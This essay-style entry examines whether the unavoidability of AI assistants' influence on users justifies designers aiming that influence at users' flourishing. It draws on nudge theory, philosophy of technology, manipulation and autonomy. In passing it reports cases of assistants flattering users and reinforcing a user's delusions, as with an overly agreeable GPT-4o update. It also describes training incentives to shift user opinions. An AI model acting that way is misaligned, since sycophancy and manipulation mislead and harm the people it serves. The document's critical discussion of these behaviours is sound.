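# Whether unavoidable influence on users justifies aiming that influence at the good

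## What the inference says and where it comes from

People who use AI assistants such as ChatGPT come away with beliefs, habits and wishes they did not have before, often without anyone at the company intending the change. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what follows. Some infer that if assistants are going to change their users anyway, developers should make sure the change is for the better. Others answer that even if some effect on users is unavoidable, deliberately seeking one is still a choice that needs defending.

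A small example is the word "delve", which the models behind ChatGPT in its first years heavily favoured over "explore" or "examine". Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, tracked the word in unscripted podcast conversations. They compared its frequency with an estimate of what it would have been without ChatGPT, based on other words with matching earlier histories. Between the 13th and 18th months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44 per cent above that estimate. The share later fell below the estimate as the public came to associate the word with machine-written prose, but "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" kept their gains.

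Podcasters may have picked up the word from one another, so the team also ran an experiment. In it, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that the team had secretly prompted to say, for instance, "mug" and avoid "cup". When participants later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its preferred word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Hiromu Yakura told Scientific American that AI is not special in influencing behaviour, but differs in the speed and scale of its arrival.

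A change of vocabulary harms nobody, but the case of Allan Brooks is more serious. Fortune (2025) reported that Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, came to believe during more than 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT that he had discovered a mathematical formula of limitless potential and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. He took about three weeks to break free, and according to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), he is now suing OpenAI. It is hard to imagine that any designer wanted Brooks to believe this, but the conversations harmed him anyway.

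*Influence* here means any change in a user's beliefs, habits or desires that comes from using an assistant, whether or not anyone intended it. The *designer* is whoever decides how to train and present the assistant, usually a firm. An *aim* is an effect that the designer chooses or trains the assistant to bring about. A *side effect* is one that nobody chose or trained the assistant to have, even if someone saw it coming. In the experiment, "mug" was an aim. As far as we know, "delve" was a side effect.

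### The argument in steps

The *inevitability argument* runs from the fact that some influence will occur whatever designers do to the conclusion that they may, or should, arrange for it to do good. Applied to assistants, it goes like this:

1. Every design of an assistant influences the people who use it.
2. So designers cannot choose whether to influence users. They can choose only which influence to have.
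3. Where nobody chooses the influence, chance or commercial incentive settles it.
4. When every available option will affect people, it is permissible (on a stronger version, required) to take the option that affects them for the better.
5. So designers may (or should) aim their assistants' influence at users' flourishing.

This argument is a reconstruction, and few defenders state every step. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, contains most of the steps. It argues that assistants are not neutral tools, because talking with them shapes how people handle uncertainty, authority and identity. Where values flatly conflict, it says, designing an AI system becomes an "inescapable exercise in normative choice". It also calls for developers to build systems that support flourishing as well as avoid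 harm.

*Flourishing* means living well overall, which includes health, relationships, character and meaning as well as pleasure. Helping users flourish differs from giving them what they ask for because, as Laukkonen and colleagues point out, people may prefer flattery over truth or a quick answer over understanding.

The first step may seem doubtful for an assistant that only supplies information. In *For Your Own Good*, Lichtenberg (2016) retells a case from the lawyer William Simon. His client, Mrs Jones, was charged with leaving the scene of a minor traffic accident and had to decide whether to accept a plea deal. Simon refused to decide for her. He gave the points in favour of the deal, then the points against, and ended by remarking that taking it "wouldn't be total justice". She was ready to refuse. A more experienced colleague then covered the same considerations, but he put the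 drawbacks of a trial last, described the remote possibility of jail in slightly more detail, and left out the closing remark. Mrs Jones took the deal. Neither lawyer had told her anything false, and both had to present the considerations in some order. Lichtenberg concludes that the line between informing people and steering them almost always breaks down in practice. An assistant that people consult about contracts and marriages has to make similar choices about order and emphasis many times a day.

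According to the third step, chance and commerce shape the influence when nobody chooses it. "Delve" is an example of chance. On commerce, *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) notes that companies have a financial motive to maximise the time users spend with chatbots, a motive that grows as advertising enters assistants. It predicts that companies will keep building excessively agreeable chatbots as long as agreement keeps users talking. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that an overly agreeable update to OpenAI's GPT-4o endorsed harmful and delusional statements in April 2025, and that the company withdrew it four days later.

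Training can produce such effects even when no one asks for them. If a system scores better when users approve of it, and users approve more after their opinions shift, the system has a *control incentive* over those opinions, meaning that changing them would raise its score.

Commercial incentive differs from chance, though, because a firm that trains an assistant to hold people's attention is already aiming the assistant's influence at a target. Someone making the argument against that firm needs to show only that flourishing is a better target than time spent. If an assistant's influence is accidental, they have to show that having a target is better than having none, which is harder.

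### Permitted or required

Steps 4 and 5 each hide two arguments, and a reader can accept one without the other.

The weak conclusion is that aiming at users' good is permissible. If every option influences people, then influencing people is not an objection to any particular option. Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, defend a version of this argument and are careful to limit what they claim for it. Their argument concerns only whether one may arrange people's surroundings with the effects in mind, not which effects to aim for, so anyone who wants to aim at flourishing has to argue for that separately.

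The strong conclusion is that designers must aim their influence at the good, and that leaving it to chance is wrong. Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who did most to launch this debate with the economist Richard Thaler, has made a similarly strong claim about public policy. In an essay whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Nudging and Choice Architecture*, he holds that ethics requires much nudging, whether our guide is welfare or autonomy.

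A permission to choose the better option is much weaker than a duty to choose it. Someone who has to walk home by one street or another may choose the one where a lonely neighbour sits outside, but it takes a further argument to show that she must. For designers, that argument would have to establish a duty to benefit users and show that the better option is identifiable and not too burdensome, and that no one has a competing claim. A designer might also have a duty to avoid the worst effects, such as what happened to Brooks, but no duty to pursue the best ones.

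### The school cafeteria

The argument predates chatbots. It began with a thought experiment in Thaler and Sunstein's *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), in which the director of a company cafeteria discovers that the order of the food affects what people take. She could (1) arrange it to make customers best off, (2) arrange it at random, or (3) maliciously try to make everyone as obese as possible. Thaler and Sunstein granted that option 1 is paternalistic, "but would anyone advocate options 2 or 3?" They concluded that the goal in such cases should be to avoid "random, arbitrary, or harmful effects" and to promote people's welfare.

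The good option looks very good on that list because the only alternatives are choosing at random and choosing to harm customers. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003), a longer article from the same year, added a more serious alternative, which is to give customers what they would choose on their own. But if the order of the dishes partly determines what customers choose, there may be no prior choice for the director to copy.

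The best-known version appeared five years later, in Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008). They name the director Carolyn and put her in charge of food for a city school system. She can raise or lower the consumption of many items by as much as 25 per cent by rearranging the displays, without changing any menu. Friends and colleagues suggest five policies: make the students best off, all things considered; choose the order at random; try to get the students to pick what they would have picked on their own; favour whichever suppliers pay the largest bribes; or maximise profits. Thaler and Sunstein favour making the students best off, which could mean steering them towards what Carolyn thinks best for them or towards what they think best for themselves.

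Random order looks like the option that best avoids taking sides, and Thaler and Sunstein allow that it is neutral "in one sense". It has *neutrality of aim*, which means not setting out to favour any conception of the good life, even if one's actions happen to favour some. It lacks *neutrality of effect*, which means having no influence on which conceptions people adopt, because children at the schools that drew the chips-first layout will eat worse than the others. For Thaler and Sunstein, neutrality of aim is not a good enough reason to choose random order if Carolyn could easily do better for most students.

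Thaler and Sunstein dismiss profit, the option closest to an AI company's situation, more briefly. They ask whether Carolyn should maximise profit if that harms the children's health, "especially since she works for the school district". That last clause matters somewhat, because a school district exists partly to look after children. A firm selling subscriptions to adults has no such role, so the easy verdict against profit in the cafeteria doesn't apply to it without further argument.

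Thaler and Sunstein also argued that making people choose for themselves doesn't avoid influencing them. Their example was the American workplace pension. In one study, initial enrolment rose from 49 to 86 per cent when the employer signed new staff up automatically and let them opt out. An employer uneasy about picking either default could require everyone to tick a box, but they replied that this too would affect enrolment, and would force a decision on employees who would rather not make one. The same objection could be made to an assistant that began by asking each user what sort of influence they wanted.

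### What exactly is inevitable

In a master class, *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler (2008) put the inference in one sentence: "Given that we can't avoid meddling, let's meddle in a good way." Much depends on what "meddling" covers. Ivanković and Moles complain that participants in the debate have called several different things inevitable, almost interchangeably. Three of them matter here.

Surroundings are the clearest example of unavoidable influence. Food has to be placed somewhere and advice has to be given in some order, and both choices affect people whether or not anyone thought about them. Critics of nudging accept this as readily as its supporters do, which is why Ivanković and Moles call it true but trivial.

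*Choice architecture* is the deliberate arrangement of the setting in which people choose, with its effects on their choices in mind. A *nudge* is a piece of choice architecture that steers people without removing options or changing incentives much, such as putting fruit at eye level. Both are avoidable, since someone can set out a cafeteria without considering how the layout will affect what people eat. Grill (2014), in *Expanding the Nudge*, gives the example of a park whose planners decide everything by cost and looks. A Zen garden there may still lead people to meditate, and the planners may even foresee this, but the effect was not part of their reason for building it. *Nudge* obscures the point by using "choice architect" for anyone responsible for the context of a decision, including the many who do not realise they are. Choice architecture in that loose sense is inevitable, but only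 because the term then covers any influence from surroundings. Ivanković and Moles do think a stricter kind of inevitability applies to a designer who can reliably predict the effects of every option.

*Paternalism* is steering or overriding people for their own good as someone else judges it. Carolyn can avoid it by aiming for profit or taking the bribes. Yet Thaler and Sunstein claimed in their 2003 article that paternalism is often unavoidable, a claim that relies on a change in what the word means. Early on, they count a policy as paternalistic only if someone selects it "with the goal of influencing" people's choices so as to make them better off. Two pages later, they call paternalism unavoidable "in the form of effects on individual choices", which leaves out the goal. By their first definition, a random cafeteria arrangement is not paternalistic, however strongly it affects what people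 eat.

Thaler and Sunstein also changed their standard for "better off". In 2003 they wanted it measured "as objectively as possible", but by 2008 they meant better off "as judged by themselves", which makes their paternalism much milder than the kind defined here.

Step 2 risks the same shift in meaning. "Designers choose only which influence to have" is true if it means that designers take on whatever influence comes with the design they pick, but false if it means that they must pick a design because of its influence. They could pick it because it is cheap or because it writes good code.

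### Where the steps can give way

A critic can challenge the argument at four points, one of which is whether aiming is avoidable even though influence is not. If aiming is avoidable, the inevitability of influence does not by itself settle anything about aims, and the argument needs another reason to judge an aim the same way as a foreseen side effect.

One objection to step 3 is that chance and commerce are not the only alternatives. A designer might hold an assistant to a professional standard of advice, as a bar association does with lawyers, or let users set the direction themselves. Laukkonen and colleagues rely on the second option when they distinguish users who authorise a system to hold them to their own higher-order goals from users whose goals someone else has defined.

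Step 4 assumes that designers can tell which influence is better. They mostly can when the choice is between apples and cakes. But Sunstein and Thaler concede in a footnote that empirical study alone will not settle whether people choose well when they marry young, or when a young unmarried woman has an abortion, because the answer depends on contested value judgments, and they decline to take sides. People bring such questions to assistants, and designers who aim at flourishing would have to decide how a good answer should affect the person who asked. Laukkonen and colleagues, who support the project, warn that a framework which treats the human good as settled "will quickly become oppressive".

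Finally, designers might know what is good for users and still lack the standing to pursue it. Grill sees nothing wrong with shaping an environment to influence behaviour, provided that the environment is one's to shape and the aim is one's legitimate concern. Children's diets are plausibly the concern of a school district, but it is much less clear that the character and relationships of several hundred million adults are the concern of a software company. Laukkonen and colleagues leave open whether individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions should define flourishing.

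## The case for aiming influence at flourishing

Laukkonen and colleagues ask readers to picture an assistant that does no observable harm and acts only on instruction, then ask, "Is this truly the ideal for individuals or society?" They think it is not, because people who could have had a wise adviser would get an obedient tool. Most work in *alignment*, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions, is about preventing harm. They call this *negative alignment* and propose *positive alignment*, which adds support for flourishing. Some of them work for AI companies, but they state that their views are not necessarily their employers'.

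VanderWeele and Teubner (2026), in *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, describe more concretely what such an aim would involve. They divide flourishing into happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security, and want developers to train language models to direct people towards all six. If someone asked about meaning in life, the assistant would suggest talking to a friend, a teacher or a priest, as well as offering something to read. After a set time, it would ask users whether they might be better off doing something else. VanderWeele and Teubner also want developers to stop making most or all companion chatbots, which they expect to make people worse at relationships with other people.

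### Answering for effects one can foresee

Philosophers of technology made a similar case well before chatbots. Verbeek (2006), in *Materializing Morality*, starts from the observation that products change what people do in ways that go beyond their function. Someone who buys a microwave oven to prepare meals quickly may end up regularly eating instant meals alone. Other products change how people see things. An ultrasound scan makes it easy to measure the thickness of a fetus's neck, which indicates the risk of Down's syndrome, so expectant parents come to see the pregnancy partly as a matter of health and disease.

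Engineers usually think only about a product's function. Verbeek argues that they still make moral choices, because ethics is about how to act and their products partly determine how people act. They therefore have a duty to users to consider these effects during design. At a minimum, they can check whether a product will influence people in undesirable ways. They can also go much further and deliberately build in influence they consider desirable.

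Responsibility for foreseeable effects requires designers only to check for harmful ones and correct them. If a firm can foresee that its assistant will encourage some users' delusions, it can meet that responsibility by fixing the fault, without having to make users wiser. To support the more ambitious option of aiming influence at flourishing, Verbeek uses an argument very close to the inevitability argument. He reasons that since technologies are always influencing what people do, "we had better try to give this influence a desirable form".

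Verbeek was defending the Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis, who had called on people to moralise their surroundings as well as one another, for example with water-saving showerheads and turnstiles that stop fare-dodgers. Critics said that this attacked human freedom and dignity, because people do not choose to do right when a machine steers them into it. Verbeek replied that laws limit freedom too, and that since few people protest against the prohibition of murder, they have little reason to protest against a speed bump where children play.

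The comparison works better for speed bumps than for influence aimed at flourishing. Murder, speeding, wasted water and unpaid fares all harm other people. Verbeek's longest example is the Dutch design collective Eternally Yours, which made a couch whose cover reveals a hidden pattern as it wears, so that owners grow attached to it and don't throw it away. This influences the owner, but for the sake of the environment. An assistant that steers a user towards better friendships does so for the user's own sake, and the law against murder is a weak precedent for that. Verbeek also replies that products can invite people to do something without forcing them, and this carries over more easily to assistants.

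Critics also accused Achterhuis of handing moral questions to engineers. Verbeek conceded that moralised technology, unlike law, does not come about democratically. But he pointed out that if nobody discusses a product's influence openly, its designers decide it alone, which is also rule by engineers. He proposed that users, pressure groups and companies meet during a product's development to try to predict its influence and agree on a design. This is a good answer to designers who would rather not think about influence. It gives much less support to a firm that decides in private what its users' flourishing consists of, because on this view the aim's legitimacy comes from the people who agreed to it.

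Verbeek thought the practical difficulties were greater than the moral ones. Technologies can have uses and effects that their designers didn't intend. The telephone began as equipment for people who were hard of hearing, and revolving doors, which keep out draughts, also keep out people in wheelchairs. Unlike the makers of doors, designers of assistants can change their product after release, as OpenAI did with its overly agreeable GPT-4o update. But that helps only with effects that show up quickly, and a gradual change in users' characters may go unnoticed for years.

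### A minimum is not a target

Laukkonen and colleagues would say that a firm could make every check Verbeek's minimal option calls for and still not know what a good assistant is like, because it would have a "floor without ceiling". They picture an assistant's possible behaviour as a landscape with several deep basins, such as manipulation and flattery. Safety rules are like hills that keep the system out of these basins but leave it on a large plain where nothing is forbidden and nothing is especially good. Positive alignment would give it better places to settle. They compare this to medicine, where a doctor's job includes promoting health as well as preventing disease.

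Firms, in a sense, already aim their systems at what people prefer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a standard training method, people judge which answers are better and the system learns to produce more answers like those. But if people prefer flattery, an assistant can learn to please them without becoming more helpful. Laukkonen and colleagues add that preferences are unstable and that technology helps shape them. An assistant could therefore end up satisfying wishes it had helped create.

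This is a strong argument against treating preferences as the target, but a weaker one for flourishing, because there are other candidates. One, which Laukkonen and colleagues discuss, is to hold each system to the standards of its role, so that an AI tutor follows the professional ethics of teaching and an AI mediator follows standards of fairness. Good tutors don't flatter their students, but they can do the job without a view on how their students should live.

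Aiming influence at flourishing may also make systems safer. Laukkonen and colleagues say that developers now deal with faults one by one, sometimes only after they have caused harm, and that no list of prohibitions can cover every situation a more capable system will meet. A system disposed to help people might avoid flattery without a rule against it. They cite psychology research which found that building up people's strengths can also reduce psychiatric symptoms. This makes the idea worth testing, but findings about patients can't show that it would work for language models.

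A designer who aims at flourishing still has to know what it is. Philosophers have identified it with pleasure, satisfied desires, the exercise of virtues, and a list of things that are good for people whether or not they want them. Laukkonen and colleagues decline to choose, partly because these goods often support one another. Someone who develops self-mastery, for example, achieves more of her goals, which makes her happier.

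Making someone happy and developing their abilities sometimes conflict, and an assistant most needs guidance when they do. For example, a man who is happy in an undemanding job might ask for help writing a letter to turn down a promotion. An assistant that aims at his happiness would write it, while one that aims at developing his abilities might first ask whether he is sure.

### Values that nobody states

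Laukkonen and colleagues argue that an assistant cannot stay out of such questions by simply being safe and helpful, because safety involves unstated values of its own. Their example is a system that refuses to help build a bomb but may help someone optimise a factory farm. Its designers have judged which harms count, and the word "safety" makes that judgement easy to miss. Such designers also tend to assume that everyone agrees about what is harmful, although cultures and individuals differ.

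Nobody can build an assistant without making value judgements, but that doesn't mean every assistant takes sides on how to live. A judge who enforces contracts favours keeping promises, but she can still be neutral about the parties' religion. Designers can likewise rule out help with weapons and fraud without aiming to influence whether a user marries or joins a monastery.

The point about hidden values most directly supports the view that designers should be open about which values they have trained into a system. This applies even more to an assistant aimed at flourishing, because its designers have more to declare. Laukkonen and colleagues accept this, warning that positive alignment can turn into paternalism if a system contains hidden beliefs about the good, pushes users towards a limited set of values and passes this off as kindness.

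### Not caring how influence works

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation is careless influence. A person manipulates you, on his definition, if he aims to make you do, think or feel something and disregards whether his method reveals to you any reasons you may have for it. By this definition, some firms that take no interest in how their assistants influence people are guilty of manipulation, which is worse than neglect.

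Manipulation in this sense doesn't have to be hidden. Klenk imagines Zaire, an online marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly what the advertisers are doing and why, but she begins to doubt that she should stay childless. The advertisers use the method because it works, and they don't care whether it helps her see a reason to have a child.

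A firm that trains its assistant to keep people talking is in much the same position, because it uses whatever achieves that aim. So defenders of flourishing can use Klenk's account against commercial influence, but not against designers who have no aim for their users, because his definition requires one. If "delve" was a side effect, nobody manipulated anyone into saying it. Klenk later explained in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the word "carelessness" had misled people by suggesting laziness, when many manipulators plan with great care. He now calls his account the indifference view.

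Good intentions don't rule out manipulation either. Klenk counts paternalist choice architects as manipulators when they choose methods because they work and don't care whether those methods give people any insight. Suppose the designers of two assistants both want a student to get some sleep before an exam. The first assistant tells her that she will remember less if she stays up. The second gives duller and duller answers after midnight until she logs off. On Klenk's definition, the second approach is manipulative even if the sleep helps her.

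Klenk doesn't think this automatically makes it wrong. Parents often influence small children in the same way, and he suspects they are often right to. Adults might reasonably object to similar treatment from a software company. His account therefore gives designers a reason to care about how they influence people, but not a reason to aim that influence at flourishing.

### Doctors, lawyers and their clients

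Laukkonen and colleagues answer the worry about treating adults as children by comparing assistants to doctors and lawyers. People hire these professionals for their knowledge and judgement, not only to carry out instructions, and trust their guidance to lead to a better outcome than they could reach alone. Because the client still makes the final decision, Laukkonen and colleagues call this "scaffolded autonomy" rather than pure paternalism. An assistant that knows more than its user could help in the same way. *The Code That Binds Us* (2024) also draws on relationships between people. It lists flourishing, benefit, autonomy and care among the values of an appropriate relationship, and examines how an assistant's relationship with a user might fall short of them.

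The analogy shows that people can welcome influence meant for their good. But it depends on the client having chosen both the professional and the subject of the consultation. If she hires a lawyer to review a lease, he has no business trying to influence her marriage, even if he is right about it. Whatever influence Mrs Jones's lawyers had on her judgement concerned the plea deal she had to decide on.

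Users choose their assistants in a weaker sense. An employer or a school may have chosen for them, and the company can change the product from one day to the next. Users may also turn to the same assistant for help with spreadsheets and with grief, so no single purpose limits what it may address. A doctor examining a knee who notices a suspicious mole will mention it, but she doesn't need to keep bringing it up, and the mole is still a matter of health, which is why people go to doctors. By analogy, an assistant may raise something serious that the user hasn't asked about, but it doesn't follow that it may try to shape his character while helping with his tax return.

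The comparison with professionals can also hold without flourishing as an aim. A competent mathematician would have told Allan Brooks early on that he had discovered nothing. Honest advice about mathematics requires that, and she could have given it without a theory of the good life.

### The safeguards

Laukkonen and colleagues think that any central attempt to define the good life ends in paternalism or authoritarianism, so they don't propose that a company settle what flourishing is and train everyone's assistant to promote it. Their definition of positive alignment requires systems to be pluralistic, which means representing several conceptions of the good and the trade-offs among them. One technique is to have a model give the whole range of defensible answers to a disputed ethical question. They also think users should set their own goals, and that someone who only wants an assistant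 to follow instructions should be able to have one.

The remaining safeguard is *polycentric* oversight, by many legitimate centres of authority instead of one. Laukkonen and colleagues imagine a market in which a parent could buy a set of values for homeschooling from an educational charity and add it to a general-purpose model. They also point to an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, in which a thousand demographically representative people were recruited to draft principles for a language model. A model trained on these principles showed less social bias and did equally well on standard tests. Laukkonen and colleagues would like future exercises to ask the public directly which conceptions of well-being a model should take into account.

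These safeguards make the position much milder than the phrase "aiming influence at flourishing" suggests. If a user picks the assistant that only follows instructions, the designer no longer aims at flourishing for that user. But somebody has to decide what the assistant does for people who never pick anything, and the designer's own view of flourishing can still shape that decision. The pension study suggests that this default could matter a great deal.

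The techniques are also immature. Laukkonen and colleagues report that choosing a perspective for a model has only a limited effect in practice, and that standard alignment training can narrow the range of opinions the model expresses.

Defenders of flourishing disagree about AI companions. Laukkonen and colleagues hope that AI will become, among other things, a companion that supports people's autonomy and well-being. VanderWeele and Teubner would discontinue most or all companion chatbots and hold developers morally and legally accountable for products that hinder human relationships.

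### What the inevitability premise adds

Most of this case doesn't depend on the claim that influence is inevitable. That part would still hold if a firm could sell an assistant that gave people the facts they asked for and otherwise left their beliefs, habits and desires unchanged.

Laukkonen and colleagues could still complain that the inert assistant wasted a chance to do good. What people prefer would still differ from what is good for them. Designers would still have to decide whether the assistant should help with bombs and factory farms, so the argument about hidden values would still hold, because it depends on value judgement being unavoidable, not influence. Klenk's charge would still apply to anyone who influenced users without caring how, and they would have less excuse, since they could have sold the inert assistant instead.

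VanderWeele and Teubner grant that many answers are relatively neutral with regard to flourishing, so their case doesn't rely on the premise that influence is unavoidable. They still recommend aiming at flourishing because they think an imperfect attempt to train models towards it would be better than the present situation, in which many systems have no meaningful guardrails. Their clearest example is a system that answers questions about how to carry out a suicide, and a firm could correct that by setting a better minimum standard.

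Verbeek's argument depends on inevitability more than the others do. If designers could build an inert assistant, one that didn't influence its users, they would still be responsible for the effects they could foresee, just as a paint manufacturer is responsible for toxic fumes and has less excuse if fume-free paint exists. But they could meet that responsibility by selling the inert assistant. Because no such assistant exists, they have to decide which influence to accept, and Verbeek can then urge them to choose a good one.

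The case for aiming influence at flourishing has to succeed on its merits. The fact that an assistant will change people somehow is no reason to think that its designers know how to change them for the better. If the case does succeed, inevitability weakens one further objection, that designers should leave users as they found them. Most of us have a similar presumption against strangers who want to improve us. It loses much of its force when nobody can leave us as we were, at least if we object to being influenced at all rather than to someone deliberately trying to improve us.

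The premise that influence is unavoidable also removes the presumption against aiming it, whatever the aim. Chinese law, as Laukkonen and colleagues note, requires generative AI to align with the core socialist values that the Communist Party sets. An official could defend this on the grounds that AI will shape citizens' values whatever anyone does, and so could a firm that wanted its assistant to make people buy more. Someone who wants to aim influence at flourishing can't object to the premise, so they have to show that the official's and the firm's aims are worse.

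The fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't excuse adding more, either. Mrs Jones's lawyer had to present the considerations in some order, so he could hardly do wrong merely by thinking about which order to use. But the need to choose an order wouldn't have justified telephoning her every evening until she took the deal.

In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) accept that influence is unavoidable without concluding that designers should aim it at flourishing. They describe a user who asks an AI system for a picture of a modern coffee shop, looks at the results and realises that she wants a quiet neighbourhood café. They argue that in cases like this the system inevitably helps to form the goal as well as to carry it out. They worry that it will narrow her options too early or steer her towards whatever suits a company. They want designers to let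 her inspect what is influencing her, go back to earlier versions, compare alternatives and change direction, so that she keeps authority over where she ends up.

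## The objection that an aim differs from a side effect

Sunstein (2024) still maintains that choice architecture is unavoidable, however committed people are to freedom and autonomy. Critics accept that influence on people is unavoidable but reply that no one has to set out to shape them. They think there is a moral reason not to, even if those people would have changed anyway.

Suppose two designs change people in exactly the same way, but the designers of only one chose it for the sake of that change. According to the objection, that design is open to a complaint that the other is not. Supporters of the objection can still accept that side effects can be harmful and that designers must not ignore them.

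Barton and Grüne-Yanoff (2015), in *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging*, count an intervention as a nudge only if it aims to steer people, and they call the intention morally relevant. It is harder to explain why the intention is relevant, and critics have given several answers. Some apply readily to a software company, but others need extra premises to apply to anyone other than governments or parents.

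### Imposing one's will

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch gave one of the best-known answers in a 2010 paper, which *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins 2018) quotes at length. Their concern is autonomy, by which they mean people's control over their own evaluations and deliberation. One employer might give staff a new option by setting up a voluntary pension plan. Another might study the limits of her employees' decision-making and design a plan around them to raise contributions. Both plans leave staff free to refuse and may make them better off, but in the second case, what staff do reflects the employer's tactics as well as their own view of the options.

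Hausman and Welch think this can be a greater threat to liberty than open coercion. A driver who wears a seat belt to avoid a fine has at least decided to comply. If subliminal messages worked, someone who brushed his teeth because a television programme had flashed "Brush your teeth!" at him would not have decided anything.

People may never persuade by reason alone, and Hausman and Welch accept that a soft smile or an air of authority may do more than the argument. They still see "a huge difference in aim and attitude" between offering someone facts and taking advantage of her inattention. William Simon's closing remark may have influenced Mrs Jones as much as his colleague's choice of order did, but on their view it would still matter if only one of the two lawyers was trying to get a particular answer from her.

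Hausman and Welch also seem to concede the inevitability argument: "When choice shaping is not avoidable, then it must be permissible." Any layout of Carolyn's cafeteria would sway some students, so hers need not make their choices any less their own than a random one would. Yet Hausman and Welch add that even when shaping is unavoidable, calculated shaping "still imposes the will of one agent on another". Their complaint in cases like this must be about how Carolyn relates to the students, rather than about the students reasoning worse than they otherwise would.

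Much of Hausman and Welch's argument concerns the method of influence more than the aim. They object to exploiting flaws in people's judgement, so they would have little against an assistant that openly argued for a change in a user's habits and left her to think about it. Parmer (2022), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that designers can manipulate people without relying on any flaw. His example is a "Wellness Guru" at a technology firm who puts bowls of fruit at the cafeteria entrance and hides the cookies under the cutlery, partly to make employees more productive. An employee who takes the first thing that is good enough is choosing sensibly, and is also doing what the Guru wanted. Parmer worries that designers can use people's good reasoning to serve the designers' own ends.

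An honest advocate also hopes his listeners will reason their way to a conclusion he has already picked. Parmer's worry is therefore most convincing when people can't see the designer's aim, or wouldn't share it if they could.

### Declining the business of improvement

Till Grüne-Yanoff made a simpler point in 2012. In a passage that Ivanković and Moles quote, he wrote that if a government decides it "has no business in improving people's welfare" through the design of choices, it does not act paternalistically in that respect. Its buildings and forms still influence people, but it has chosen not to use that influence to improve their welfare.

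A firm can likewise decide that its users' characters are not its concern and judge the assistant only on whether its answers are correct and useful. But to count as declining to aim its influence, the firm also has to give up its other aims for users, including any aim of keeping them talking.

An authority's ability to decline a job doesn't show that it should. Libertarianism offers governments one reason to decline. Mills (2017), in *The Choice Architect's Trilemma*, points out that libertarians care about the purposes of policy as well as its methods. They think a state exists to protect people's rights, so it has no reason to improve anyone's life, however gently. A firm's purposes are not limited in this way. It could sell an assistant that promises to make customers more patient, and people could buy it for that reason. We therefore need a different explanation of what would be wrong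 with pursuing the same aim for customers who came for something else.

### Being under someone else's control

Wilkinson, a political theorist who has written on when nudging is manipulative, argues that we dislike manipulation when someone uses it to sell us things, so we shouldn't like it from governments either. In a 2013 paper quoted by Ivanković and Moles, he writes that a random layout leaves nobody "under anyone else's control". A cafeteria that arranges its food at random may lead children to eat a lot of chips, but no one is using the arrangement to control them.

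Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, makes this idea precise by saying that A has *alien control* over B when A has a power to influence B's life that B does not control. The idea comes from republican political philosophy, particularly from Philip Pettit, who holds that people are free only if nobody has uncontrolled power over their choices. In one of Pettit's examples, a man who wants to eat less sugar gives his partner the key to the sweet cupboard, on the understanding that he can have it back at a day's notice. The partner interferes with what he eats, but the man controls that interference.

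This helps to explain why good results may not satisfy the critics. Schmidt notes that on some accounts of autonomy, being subject to another person's will is objectionable even if that person wants what you want. On these accounts, it also usually matters more than being subject to faults in your own decision-making, which may lead you to choose badly but don't subject you to anyone else's will.

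Schmidt himself defends nudging by governments, which he thinks avoids alien control if it meets two conditions. The first is transparency. People needn't notice every nudge, but a watchful person should be able to spot each one and understand its purpose without unreasonable effort. Few car buyers know which safety regulations shaped their car, but they could find out. Subliminal advertising fails the test even if the government announces the programme, because nobody can detect the individual messages. Openness needn't make a nudge useless. In an experiment Schmidt cites on advance directives, in which people record their wishes about future medical care, telling people that a default was there to influence them did not make it less effective.

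The second condition is democratic control. Citizens must share influence over policy equally, through elections and through the courts, regulators and pressure groups that keep watch on officials. Schmidt distinguishes this control from consent. If the man with the sweet tooth had given his partner the key for good, he would have consented to his partner's power but then lost control of it. Clicking "I agree" on an assistant's terms of service is closer to this than to consent that leaves the user in control.

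Schmidt's account doesn't quite match the objection because it is mainly about power. For republicans, power that you don't control makes you less free even if its holder never uses it. A firm that could retrain its assistant to change how millions of people think already has such power, and would keep it if it declined to aim its influence at anything. The aim still matters, since Schmidt holds that only intentional influence can impose someone's will and that republicans regard power as worse when someone exercises it. But if users or the public controlled what the firm did, most of his complaint would disappear, even if the firm kept its aim.

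### Neutral aims without neutral effects

John Rawls accepted that influence is unavoidable but denied that this justifies aiming it. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he asked how a government should treat citizens who disagree, reasonably and permanently, about religion and how to live. A government can't achieve neutrality of effect, because any constitution helps some ways of life to spread and leaves others with few followers. Rawls thought it futile to try to counteract this, but he held that a just government could and would maintain neutrality of aim.

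Rawls applied the distinction between aim and side effect to the schooling of children whose parents belong to religious groups that keep apart from the modern world. He wanted the state to teach these children their constitutional rights so that they know, for instance, that leaving their faith is not a crime. He admitted that such lessons might in effect give children a liberal outlook on life as a whole, and that the state might have to accept this with regret. But in his view the state may not give the lessons in order to produce that outlook. If Rawls is right, a government can be certain that it will influence people's ideas of the good life and still have a duty not to aim at influencing them.

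Neutrality of aim is compatible with promoting some values. Rawls thought a government could encourage tolerance and fair-mindedness, because citizens with different faiths need these to cooperate. A designer who followed him could train an assistant to be honest and civil without taking a view on whether its users should be ambitious or devout.

Rawls's argument doesn't apply to private firms as it stands. He was writing about basic political institutions, which people are born into and can't easily leave, and which back their decisions with force. Because this force belongs to all citizens, no group may use it to promote its own creed. But a Catholic university may promote Catholicism, and a magazine may promote vegetarianism. A firm could say that its assistant is more like the magazine than like a political institution.

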